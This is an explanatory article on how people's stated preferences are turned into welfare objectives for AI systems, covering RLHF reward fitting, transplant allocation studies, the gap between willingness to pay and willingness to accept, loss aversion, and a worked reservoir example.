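# Aggregating stated preferences into welfare objectives for AI systems

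## How people's answers become an objective for a machine

A welfare objective is a number, meant to measure how well people fare, that an AI system is designed to maximise. The developers of a system that acts for many people can define this number themselves, or they can ask those people what they would prefer and combine the answers. Economists have asked the public such questions since the 1960s to value things that have no market price, such as a wilderness area. Computer scientists now use them to train machines, and the method still has an old difficulty. People often mind losing a thing far more than they would have wanted to gain it, and the combined number may not reflect that.

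Chat models are the most familiar case. Their developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, train a scoring model to predict the choices, and then adjust the chat model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing many people's preferences into a single score.

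Other systems ration scarce goods. Asking people to choose between two patient profiles is a popular way to collect moral preferences for AI, according to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Researchers have done this for kidneys, and in 2020 Freedman and colleagues used such choices to build a tie-breaking score. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests, chances fell the most for patient–donor pairs with the least sought-after blood-group combinations, while many other pairs' chances stayed the same. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues worked with choices about kidneys, donated food, chat responses and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom a runaway vehicle should spare).

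Planners choose policies for a whole population. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers to maximise the sum of uᵢ/zᵢ, where uᵢ is a worker's utility and zᵢ is that worker's pre-tax income. The utilities came from a formula rather than a survey, so the study covers how to use utilities to choose a policy, but not how to derive them from people's answers.

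### From a question to a decision

A study of heart transplants covers the whole route. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked participants to compare pairs of hypothetical outcomes for a transplant system, described by measures such as deaths on the waiting list, results after surgery, geographic ease and equity. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm had estimated the weight w that each participant gave to each measure x, and with it a utility for that person:

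u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The researchers combined the individual utilities into one and searched for the allocation policy that scored highest on it. Their policy reached 95% of the best score achievable with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Because both policies were scored with the combined utility, these figures show that the optimisation worked but not that the combined utility was right. The United States already uses this approach to allocate lungs, with a weighted score that draws on stakeholders' comparisons of patients' attributes.

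A loss can go unrecorded at any step in this process, starting with the question. Participants can give weight only to the measures they are shown, and a form that accepts only a dollar figure can't record the answer that no amount would be enough. People may also object to decisions made before the questions were written. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in building an AI system at which the public could have a say. These include the choice of training objective and the earlier decision about whether anyone should build the system at all.

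An analyst can lose more information when turning answers into a utility. A choice of A over B shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues imagine two populations choosing between two responses. In the first, nobody cares which response appears. In the second, half the people strongly support one response and half strongly support the other. If every person makes a single comparison, the two populations produce the same totals.

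Zilberstein and colleagues chose a weighted sum as the utility function partly because they proved that, in the worst case, the information needed to find the best outcome under arbitrary utilities grows exponentially with the number of measures. But a weighted sum treats a ten-point fall in a measure as exactly as bad as a ten-point rise is good, so it cannot represent a person who minds the fall more. Language models that also read participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than the weighted sum did, which counts in its favour. However, the comparisons were hypothetical, and participants did not have to give up anything of their own.

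The next step is to add up people's utilities, and in that total many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues took 2,387 people's preferences between chat responses and calculated that a model maximising the plain sum of their utilities would leave some of them worse off than if a coin toss had picked each response. A rule that ignores the strength of preferences can do far more damage. If the system settles each question by following one person drawn at random, a small group with a very strong preference will mostly lose to a large majority with a weak one. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, such a rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, though they did not find the pattern behind that worst case in any of their four datasets.

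The last step is optimisation, which can magnify a small mistake in the total. In the standard form of RLHF, developers set a parameter β that controls how strongly the chat model favours high-scoring responses. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(0.1β). That factor is about 1.1 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 50. When a planner must either build something or leave it unbuilt, a small mistake in the total can reverse the whole decision.

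### What the answers measure

A person who ranks three holiday destinations gives ordinal information, which shows the order of their preferences but not how much more they prefer one destination to another. Cardinal utility includes the sizes of these differences, so it can show whether moving from the second choice to the first matters twice as much to the person as moving from the third to the second. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If W represents someone's cardinal utility, so does aW + b for any positive a and any b.

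A stated preference is what a person says they would choose, pay or accept when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actual choices. A commuter who tells a survey that she would cycle if the city built a bike lane has stated a preference, while her daily drive is evidence of a revealed one. Neither kind is fully reliable. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, describes a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the user prefers them, although the user may want healthier food and be giving in to habit.

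Many surveys ask for sums of money, and there are two sums to ask for. Suppose a bar is about to open below a tenant's bedroom. Her willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would give up to prevent it, and her willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take in compensation for putting up with it. If u(m, 0) is her utility with money m and a quiet flat, and u(m, 1) her utility with the same money and the noise, then

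u(m − WTP, 0) = u(m, 1) and u(m + WTA, 1) = u(m, 0).

A person's means limit her willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid a loss, but not the compensation she is willing to accept for it (WTA). She may also decline to name any sum, which survey researchers class as a protest answer. Standard theory holds that WTP and WTA should be close when the sums are small relative to a person's income. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reported that WTA was much larger in most surveys about such things as clean air and public parks. Practitioners nonetheless trusted the theory and habitually asked for WTP even where compensation was the issue, a choice of question that can understate the loss.

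The same article illustrates most of the terms for loss with everyday examples. A reference point is the situation against which a person judges a change to be a gain or a loss. In one experiment, people chose between the same two jobs each time, one with little company and a 20-minute commute, the other more sociable but with a 60-minute commute. When the experimenters described the person's current job as isolated but ten minutes away, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. When they described it as very sociable but 80 minutes away, 33% did.

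Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and λ is the ratio of the loss's weight to the gain's. Kahneman and colleagues put λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. Someone with that λ will turn down a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $60. The bet is worth $20 on average, but with the loss counted double it comes to ½ × 100 − ½ × 2 × 60 = −10. Researchers disagree about why people weigh losses this way and whether they are wrong to.

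The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87. A third group chose between a mug and cash and switched to the cash at $3.12, although at every price they faced the same two outcomes as the sellers.

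Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. A survey asked Californian electricity customers to rank six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with very reliable service ranked their own combination first, and under 6% preferred the less reliable service that other customers had, at a 30% lower rate. Of the customers with that less reliable service, 58% ranked it first. They may have learned to live with power cuts, an explanation that Kahneman and colleagues could not rule out.

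Attachment means valuing a particular home, place, job or way of life more than a substitute. For example, a widow might refuse to exchange her flat for a larger one two streets away because she raised her children in the old one. She cannot replace that flat with one just like it, as a student who parts with a mug can.

### One person's utility against another's

A social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's individual welfare into one figure for the group. Flatmates who set the thermostat to maximise their total comfort are using one, and flatmates who consider only whoever is least comfortable are using another. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities favours the first option. The AI Economist, an automated planner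 by Zheng and colleagues (2022), searched for good tax schedules in a simulated economy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare ranking of its schedules depends on which social welfare function the designers pick.

Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying one person's numbers by ten doesn't change that person's preferences, but it can change which option has the highest total across several people. A person's choices don't reveal the correct rate for converting their numbers into anyone else's. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that adding different people's utilities "seems to make no sense", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

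Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings, without comparing how strongly different people feel. With three or more options, no such rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, judging each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and making nobody a dictator. Majority voting fails because it doesn't always produce a ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

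Amartya Sen showed how to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by extending the framework to allow comparisons of welfare between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if it is meaningful to compare different people's levels of welfare, or the sizes of their gains and losses, then some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that the weights in this sum express the comparisons between people. So anyone who builds an objective by adding up people's utilities has decided, deliberately or by default, how much one person's loss counts against another's gain.

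### The reservoir

In a hypothetical case, a proposed reservoir would flood a village of 100 households. It would be worth $150 to each of 50,000 households in a nearby city, or $7.5 million in all. Each village household would pay up to $30,000 to stop it. Ninety of them would each accept $80,000 to leave, and the other ten would refuse any sum. Households in both places average 2.5 people.

There are five main views on what an AI planner should do with facts like these:

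- Add up money values, meaning what each household would pay or accept.
- Add up utilities learned from people's comparisons of outcomes.
- Add up reported well-being, which people give by rating how their own lives are going.
- Correct people's preferences for bias, and only then add them up.
- Replace the sum with limits on what the majority may impose, a requirement of consent, or a bargain between the parties.

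These views differ on three questions. The first is whether people's answers and behaviour show what they value. Adding up money values or learned utilities assumes that they do, while anyone who corrects for bias thinks the evidence must be adjusted first. The second is whether reluctance to lose something is a preference or a mistake, which determines how much of the gap between $30,000 and $80,000 belongs in the objective. The third is whether money can measure an attachment to a home, a place or a job. If it cannot, the planner has no figure to enter for the ten households that would not sell.

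## Adding up money values

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect of a decision into money, adds up the gains and subtracts the losses. The United States wrote it into law for flood-control projects in 1936, and governments now use it for roads, medicines and safety rules. An AI planner could adopt it almost unchanged. It would estimate what each household would pay for an option, or accept as compensation for it, and choose the option with the highest total.

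### The case for a single scale

Anyone deciding whether to build a reservoir has to weigh the water it would supply against the homes it would destroy, whether or not they state a rate of exchange between the two. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis want that rate written down. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to value effects in pounds where they can and to describe the remaining effects beside the total.

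Leaving an effect unpriced also has risks, because people may take the missing figure for a zero. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on the health harms its air-pollution rules prevent, saying the old figures conveyed too much certainty. It still planned to report the cuts in emissions, but Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline that said the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars".

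A sum of money also reflects how much people care, which a simple vote doesn't. If the city and the village voted on the reservoir, the city would win by 500 to 1 however much the villagers stood to lose. In a cost-benefit analysis, the 100 village households outweigh the 50,000 city households if the average village household loses more than $75,000. The UK government calls a figure like this, at which the verdict changes, a switching value, and requires officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. Anyone who disputes the planner's estimate of the villagers' loss can then check whether a different estimate would change the verdict.

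Defenders add that the prices come from the people themselves, so the planner doesn't decide how much a villager should mind losing a house or how much a city household should want water.

### Winners who could pay the losers

Almost every large project leaves somebody worse off, so a rule that allowed only changes that hurt nobody would block nearly all of them. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker test: a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. John Hicks soon added a second test, which a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Economists usually call this approach the Kaldor–Hicks test.

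The compensation is hypothetical, so under the test the planner may build the reservoir and pay the villagers nothing. If the city really paid them enough, they would be no worse off and would have much less to complain about. Hicks defended the test by arguing that a society which keeps choosing projects this way will probably leave nearly everyone better off in the long run, since the people who lose from one project gain from others. That is plausible for road junctions but much less so for people who lose their village, because few later projects will benefit them enough to make up for that loss.

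To apply the test, an analyst needs a precise measure of each person's gain or loss. Write u(m, 0) for a person's utility with money m and no project, and u(m, 1) for the same person's utility with the same money and the project. The compensating variation (CV) is the sum that, if the person paid it after the change, would return them to their original utility. The equivalent variation (EV) is the sum that would make the person as well off without the change as the change would have made them:

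u(m − CV, 1) = u(m, 0) and u(m + EV, 0) = u(m, 1).

CV and EV are both positive for someone who gains and negative for someone who loses. For a city household, CV is the most it would pay for the reservoir and EV is the least it would accept to go without. For a village household, CV is minus its willingness to accept (WTA), and EV is minus its willingness to pay (WTP). As long as the project doesn't move market prices much, adding up everyone's CV gives Kaldor's test, and adding up EV gives Hicks's.

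In the reservoir case, the two totals have opposite signs. The table assumes that a city household would want $150 to give up the reservoir, the same amount it would pay to get it. For each of the ten households that refuse to sell, the table provisionally uses $80,000, the price the other ninety named.

| Measure | City's gain | Village's loss | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating variation (village's WTA) | $7.5 million | $8 million | −$0.5 million | Don't build |
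| Equivalent variation (village's WTP) | $7.5 million | $3 million | +$4.5 million | Build |

The two rows assume the same preferences but differ in who holds the right to the valley. A planner who uses WTA treats the villagers as owners whom the city has to buy out, while one who uses WTP treats the city as entitled to flood the valley unless the villagers can pay it to stop. No survey can settle which is right, because that is a question about law or justice. Developers who program a system to value every effect by WTP have answered it in the city's favour, possibly without noticing.

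Kaldor's test can also favor whatever already exists. Suppose the reservoir had been there for years and someone proposed draining it to restore the village. If the former residents would pay $3 million and the city would want $7.5 million to agree, the proposal fails, even though the test would also reject flooding the valley if it were dry now.

### Getting a price from a yes or a no

An unflooded valley has no market price, so analysts have to find these sums some other way. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a change and ask people how much money it is worth to them. Early surveys asked respondents to name a figure. Most researchers now propose a figure and ask for a yes or a no. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) describe this format as the field's accepted gold standard.

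The survey opens with a scenario, such as a plan to buy marginal farmland and let it return to wetland for migrating birds. It also specifies how people would pay, ideally through a tax that everyone would owe if the plan went ahead. Someone who expects the survey to influence the decision then has no reason to vote yes at a price above what the plan is worth to them. If payment were voluntary, they could vote yes and later keep their money. (Whether people answer as they would really act is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

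Each respondent sees one price A, called the bid, which the researchers assign at random. A person should say yes if their WTP is at least A, so the share of people saying yes at each price traces out how WTP varies across the population. Whitehead and colleagues work through a textbook example with ten bids from $5 to $50, in which the share of yes answers falls from 91% to 2%. They supposed that 100 people had answered at each bid and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

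Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βA))), with α = 2.80 and β = −0.14.

The curve crosses 50% at A = −α/β = 2.80/0.14 = $20. Half the population would pay more than that, so $20 is the median WTP. It is also the mean, because the curve is symmetrical. To get a total, the analyst multiplies the mean by the number of affected households. For 50,000 households, the wetland would be worth $1 million.

Other methods gave similar answers on these tidy data. A straight line fitted to the same votes gave $21. The Turnbull estimator, a conservative method that assigns each group of respondents the lowest value consistent with their answers, gave $18.

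Whitehead and colleagues collected 120 data sets from real surveys in 51 published articles. In 22% of the comparisons between one bid and another, support did not fall as the price rose, contrary to theory. At the top of the price range, an average of 23% of people still said yes, and the data don't show how much more they would have paid. Analysts have to extend the curve past the last bid, and the mean can depend heavily on how they do this. Across the data sets, the Turnbull estimates averaged 332, a common estimate of the median averaged 465, and two methods that are sensitive to the highest bids averaged over 1,000. These averages mix currencies, so only the comparison between methods is informative, but it means that the choice of formula could triple the measured value of the same votes.

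The choice between mean and median matters in the village too. A Kaldor–Hicks total needs the mean, because only the mean multiplied by the number of households gives the sum of their WTAs. With ten households refusing any price, the mean WTA has no finite value. The median is $80,000 regardless of what the ten would say, so a planner who multiplies it by 100 gets $8 million, a total that doesn't reflect their refusal.

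### Getting a price from a choice between packages

A discrete choice experiment can estimate the money value of several features of a plan at once. Researchers break the plan down into attributes, including its cost, and vary them to create alternatives. Respondents see two or three alternatives at a time, often including the present situation, and pick the one they like best. Each person usually makes several choices.

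Suppose that researchers offered the city's households water plans that differed in two attributes, the number of days of water restrictions each summer and a one-off charge in dollars. The researchers would assume that a plan's utility is a weighted sum plus some random variation:

V = −0.03 × (days of restrictions) − 0.01 × (charge).

In a logit model, the chance that a household picks plan A over plan B is exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)). The researchers choose the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. With the coefficients above, a plan with 10 days of restrictions and a $100 charge has V = −1.3, and a plan with 60 days and no charge has V = −1.8, so the model predicts that 62% of households will pick the first plan.

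Willingness to pay (WTP) is a ratio of two coefficients. One day of restrictions lowers a household's utility by 0.03 units and paying one dollar lowers it by 0.01, so the household would pay up to 0.03/0.01 = $3 to avoid a day of restrictions and $150 to avoid 50 days. If the first plan's charge rose from $100 to $150, the model would predict an even split between the two plans.

Like the weighted sum in the heart-transplant study, this model cannot give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It therefore makes WTP and WTA equal, whatever the respondents feel. Researchers can avoid this by estimating separate coefficients for improvements on the present situation and for deteriorations, if their survey included both.

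### How far apart the two sums are

John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA was on average about seven times WTP. The ratio was highest for public goods that nobody trades, at about 10. It was about 3 for ordinary private goods and about 2 in experiments with money-like items such as lottery tickets.

Later reviews found smaller gaps. *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tunçel and Hammitt's meta-analysis found an overall ratio of 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. Rotteveel and colleagues' own review covered only healthcare and found 13 papers with ratios between 0.60 and 4.01. They obtained the individual answers behind six of these papers, which gave a ratio of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.28).

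That estimate leaves out anyone who answered zero to either question, because the statistical method used logarithms and zero has no logarithm. Of 3,106 people with usable answers, 299 would pay nothing but wanted some compensation. Some of them may not have valued the service, while others may have been rejecting the question, and the researchers couldn't tell which. They report that the treatment of zeros considerably affected the ratio.

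In the reservoir case, the decision changes when the ratio of WTA to WTP passes 2.5, since $3 million × 2.5 = $7.5 million. If a planner had asked the villagers only for their WTP and scaled it up by a published average, the decision would depend on which average the planner used. The healthcare ratio would put the villagers' loss at $5.6 million, and the planner would build. The overall ratio would give $9.8 million and the environmental ratio $18.7 million, and the planner would not build. It is hard to say which category a village belongs in, so a planner who needs WTA has to ask for it.

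### A large gap without any bias

It is tempting to treat a ratio of 6 or 10 as proof that people are confused, since standard theory expects a small gap when the sums are small relative to income. In 1991 Michael Hanemann showed that this expectation is wrong for goods that come in fixed amounts, such as a public park, because the gap also depends on whether money can buy a substitute. For modest changes his result is approximately

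WTA − WTP ≈ (η/σ) × S²/m.

Here S is the value of the change, m is the person's income, η measures how strongly demand for the good rises with income, and σ measures how easily other goods can replace it. As σ approaches zero, the gap grows without limit. A person with no substitute available can pay only what they have, but there may be no sum that would make up for the loss.

A made-up utility function reproduces the villagers' figures. Suppose a household has $96,000 to spend, its utility from m thousand dollars is −96/m, and losing its home lowers its utility by 5/11, or about 0.45. Its utility is −1 at the start and would fall to about −1.45 if it lost the home without compensation. Paying $30,000 to keep the home would leave it with $66,000 and a utility of −96/66, which is also about −1.45, so its WTP is $30,000. Losing the home with $80,000 in compensation would leave it with $176,000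 and a utility of −96/176 − 5/11 = −1, the same as at the start, so its WTA is $80,000.

Money matters less to this household the more it has. The household has no reference point or loss aversion, and it makes no mistakes. If losing the home lowered its utility by 1 instead of 5/11, it would pay only $48,000 to keep the home, but no amount of money would compensate it for the loss. So even the ten refusals could come from consistent preferences.

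The same reasoning fails for small, replaceable things. In the mug experiment, the sellers' and buyers' prices were $4.25 apart. For someone with an income of $20,000 and a mug worth about $5, Hanemann's formula yields a gap that large only if η/σ is about 3,400, which is far too high for an object with close substitutes in any shop. So some gaps need a psychological explanation. But a gap's size isn't enough to tell whether it needs one, and a planner would need evidence about the villagers' means and alternatives before treating their extra $50,000 as an error.

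### Why officials ask for the smaller sum

Jack Knetsch, one of the economists behind the mug experiments, argued that analysts should value losses by WTA. He defined losses and gains relative to the state of affairs that people regard as normal. Analysts should use the sum people would accept to put up with a project that makes them worse off than that, and the sum they would pay for one that makes them better off. Knetsch extended the argument to repairs. Cleaning up a beach after an oil spill reverses a loss, so residents' WTP for a clean beach understates what the cleaning is worth to them. He warned that using WTP throughout would lead governments to approve too many harmful projects and to spend too little on preventing damage.

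Rotteveel and colleagues apply the same distinction to health insurance. They suggest that if patients place more value on keeping a treatment than on gaining one, an insurer might reasonably use a higher cost threshold when deciding whether to drop a treatment than when deciding whether to add one. An existing treatment would then have to be noticeably worse value for money before dropping it improved welfare.

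Most agencies nevertheless rely on WTP. It is easier to measure, since respondents are used to paying for things and their income limits their answers. Questions about compensation more often produce refusals or enormous figures. In 1993 an expert panel that included Kenneth Arrow, convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, endorsed surveys in the form of a referendum. In a passage quoted by Whitehead and colleagues, the panel recommended them as a source of conservative estimates of WTP, and hence of the compensation due after an oil spill.

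Whether a low figure is conservative depends on how it is used. In a lawsuit over a spill, it protects the defendant from paying too much. When a planner is deciding whether to flood a village, a low figure for the villagers' loss makes flooding, which is irreversible, look better. The practical objections to WTA are good reasons to design the questions carefully, but they don't show that WTP measures the right thing.

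Official manuals in the United States and Britain lean towards WTP. The American manual on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4 (2003), describes WTP as the measure economists generally prefer and the easier one to obtain, though it accepts WTA as valid and acknowledges that the two can differ widely. In *The Green Book*, the UK government defines stated-preference valuation as asking people what they would be willing to pay. It considers the answers unreliable and lets officials use them only when they lack robust evidence from people's behaviour.

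### Whose dollars count for more

WTP depends on both how much a person wants something and how much a dollar matters to them. In the choice experiment, the price of a day without restrictions was the utility of that day divided by the utility of a dollar. If two households would benefit equally from the water but a dollar matters half as much to the richer one, the richer one will pay twice as much, and a planner who adds up WTP will record its benefit as twice as large. WTA has the same problem, because a richer household generally needs more money to make up for the same loss.

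The usual remedy is to multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight. Equitable Growth, in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), recommends this as a correction for a bias against people on low incomes. The UK government's formula is

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

with incomes adjusted for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2.46, and a group on twice the median gets 0.41.

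Suppose the villagers earn half the national median and the city's households earn the median. The villagers' WTP of $3 million then counts as $7.4 million, just short of the city's $7.5 million, and the planner still builds. If the city's households earned 10% more than the median, their gain would count as only $6.6 million and the planner would not build. An error of a few per cent in an income estimate could change the decision, which is a reason to follow the UK government's rule that officials must show weighted and unweighted totals side by side.

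Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, opposes putting weights into the total. Cordes, an economist who reviewed a draft of the American manual for the government, argues that a weighted sum mixes whether a rule is efficient with whether its effects are fair. In Cordes's view, analysts should report who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. Cordes also doubts the premise that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, which doesn't follow even if an extra dollar means less to one person as that person gets richer.

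The second objection restates the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities, and it also applies to unweighted sums, which give everyone's dollar a weight of 1. Equal weights are defensible if the total is meant only to measure efficiency and someone else will consider fairness afterwards, but they are much harder to defend if the total is a welfare objective that an AI system will maximise directly, because then nobody does.

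Analysts who use weights also need to know who ends up with the gains and losses, which may not be the people who receive them first. Cordes gives the example of a limit on carbon emissions, where companies may pass the costs on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers the same problem for British transport projects. For example, a faster train might save poor commuters time, but their landlords might then raise the rent.

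The United States briefly adopted weights. In November 2023 the government replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4 with one that kept the draft's recommendations for using them (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as an option based on the marginal utility of income, meaning the value of one more dollar to people at each income level. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), that directed the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. Under the 2003 version, analysts count every dollar equally and describe the distribution of gains and losses separately.

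An American analyst following that manual in 2026 would therefore present the reservoir's unweighted total and add a note about the villagers' incomes. A British analyst could show the weighted total as well. But distributional weights correct only for differences in income, so if the villagers earned the national median, their weight would be 1 and the analyst would still have to choose between $30,000 and $80,000 for each home.

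## Adding up utilities learned from people's comparisons

A planner can ask people which of two outcomes they prefer instead of asking for dollar figures. With enough answers, it can estimate each person's utility and choose the option with the highest total utility. Villagers don't have to name a price for their homes, and being rich doesn't give a household's answers more weight. People can also compare things they would struggle to price, such as two replies from a chatbot.

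### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 30% chance that a reservoir floods a village and a 70% chance that nothing happens. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same of whoever ranks gambles on behalf of the group. He also assumed Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the group's ranking puts them level too. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum, because under these assumptions the group's utility has to take the form

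W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n,

apart from an added constant that changes no decision.

The proof starts with two gambles where each person expects the same utility from both. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group's utility can depend only on the list U₁, …, U_n. For a coin toss between gambles A and B, each person's utility is halfway between their utilities for A and B, and the group's utility is likewise halfway between its utilities for A and B. At other odds, each of these utilities is an average weighted by the odds. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

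In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that a group's preferences should follow expected utility. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only available kidney, and a hospital thinks it equally good for either of them to get it. Expected utility requires the hospital to regard a coin toss as no better than giving the kidney to the first patient, even though the toss gives both a chance. Defenders can reply that unfair treatment is itself a bad outcome and should count in the patients' utilities. Amartya Sen objected that a utility inferred from gambles measures how much risk a person would take to get something, which may differ from how much good it would do them.

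The theorem also does not determine the weights. A planner could give each villager the same weight as each city resident, or 600 times as much, without violating any of the assumptions. Harsanyi took people's utilities as given, but AI developers have to estimate them.

### One reward for everybody

The most widely used method of estimating them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a technique that all the leading AI labs use. The scoring model that developers fit to people's choices is usually a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone chooses response A over response B is

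Pr(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the reward, a score for each response. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95% of the time. Like economists, who use the same formula to analyse discrete choice experiments, developers pick the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

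Developers fit one set of rewards to everybody's answers, as if a single person had given them all. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. Developers then train the model to maximise its average reward, while limiting how far its probabilities for different responses can move from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Without the limit, the model could learn to produce strange responses that score well only because their fitted rewards are too high.

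Pooling the answers would do no harm if people had the same utilities and differed only by random mistakes. When they really disagree, the fit combines their preferences by a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. This is the same as counting the head-to-head comparisons each candidate wins across all voters.

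The connection comes from the fitting procedure. Suppose developers ask about every pair of responses equally often, and write p(a, b) for the share of people who choose a over b. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b), with the sum running over the other responses.

A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The response with the highest reward is therefore the one people choose most often over the alternatives. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up with this voting rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine people's preferences.

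Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the rule ignores how strongly people feel about an option. Each person adds to an option's Borda count the share of options that they like less. If someone ranks an option last out of ten, it gets nothing from them, whether it would annoy them slightly or ruin them. The researchers give the example of an invented chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer users need that information to work out how they can afford college. Including it gives the higher average utility, but training on everyone's pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

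Playing down extreme utilities can also be an advantage, since it would be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled rewards rank options exactly as average utility does when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently from one option to the next. This condition might roughly hold for ten ways to phrase a recipe, but it doesn't hold when one of the options floods some people's homes.

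The rule also depends on which pairs the developers ask about. *Aggregation* warns that if they show some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, more often than others, the rewards no longer match an ordinary Borda count.

### Why mistakes carry information

Although a single choice doesn't show how strongly a person feels, people who barely prefer an option sometimes pick the other one by mistake, while people who strongly prefer it almost never do. The mistakes therefore contain some information about strength of feeling. To describe this, researchers give each person their own utilities u and write

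Pr(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))),

where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the β that developers set during training.) A large β means that people make few mistakes.

Suppose an option raises utility by 0.1 for 60% of people, compared with the alternative, and lowers it by 0.8 for the other 40%. The mean change is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.26, so a planner who maximised average utility would reject the option.

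| β | Supporters who choose it | Opponents who choose it | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 31% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

When β is small, the option's share of comparisons is close to ½ + β × (mean utility)/4, so it is below half whenever the mean is negative. At β = 5 the option still loses, with 38% of comparisons, because its mild supporters often pick the alternative and its opponents hardly ever pick the option. As β rises further, supporters choose the option more reliably, while opponents already choose it so rarely that they can't lower its share much more. The option wins above about β = 16, and at β = 50 its share is almost exactly the share of people who support it, as in an ordinary vote.

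Clearer questions and more careful participants usually count as improvements to such data, but if each person answers only once, they remove the information about how much people care.

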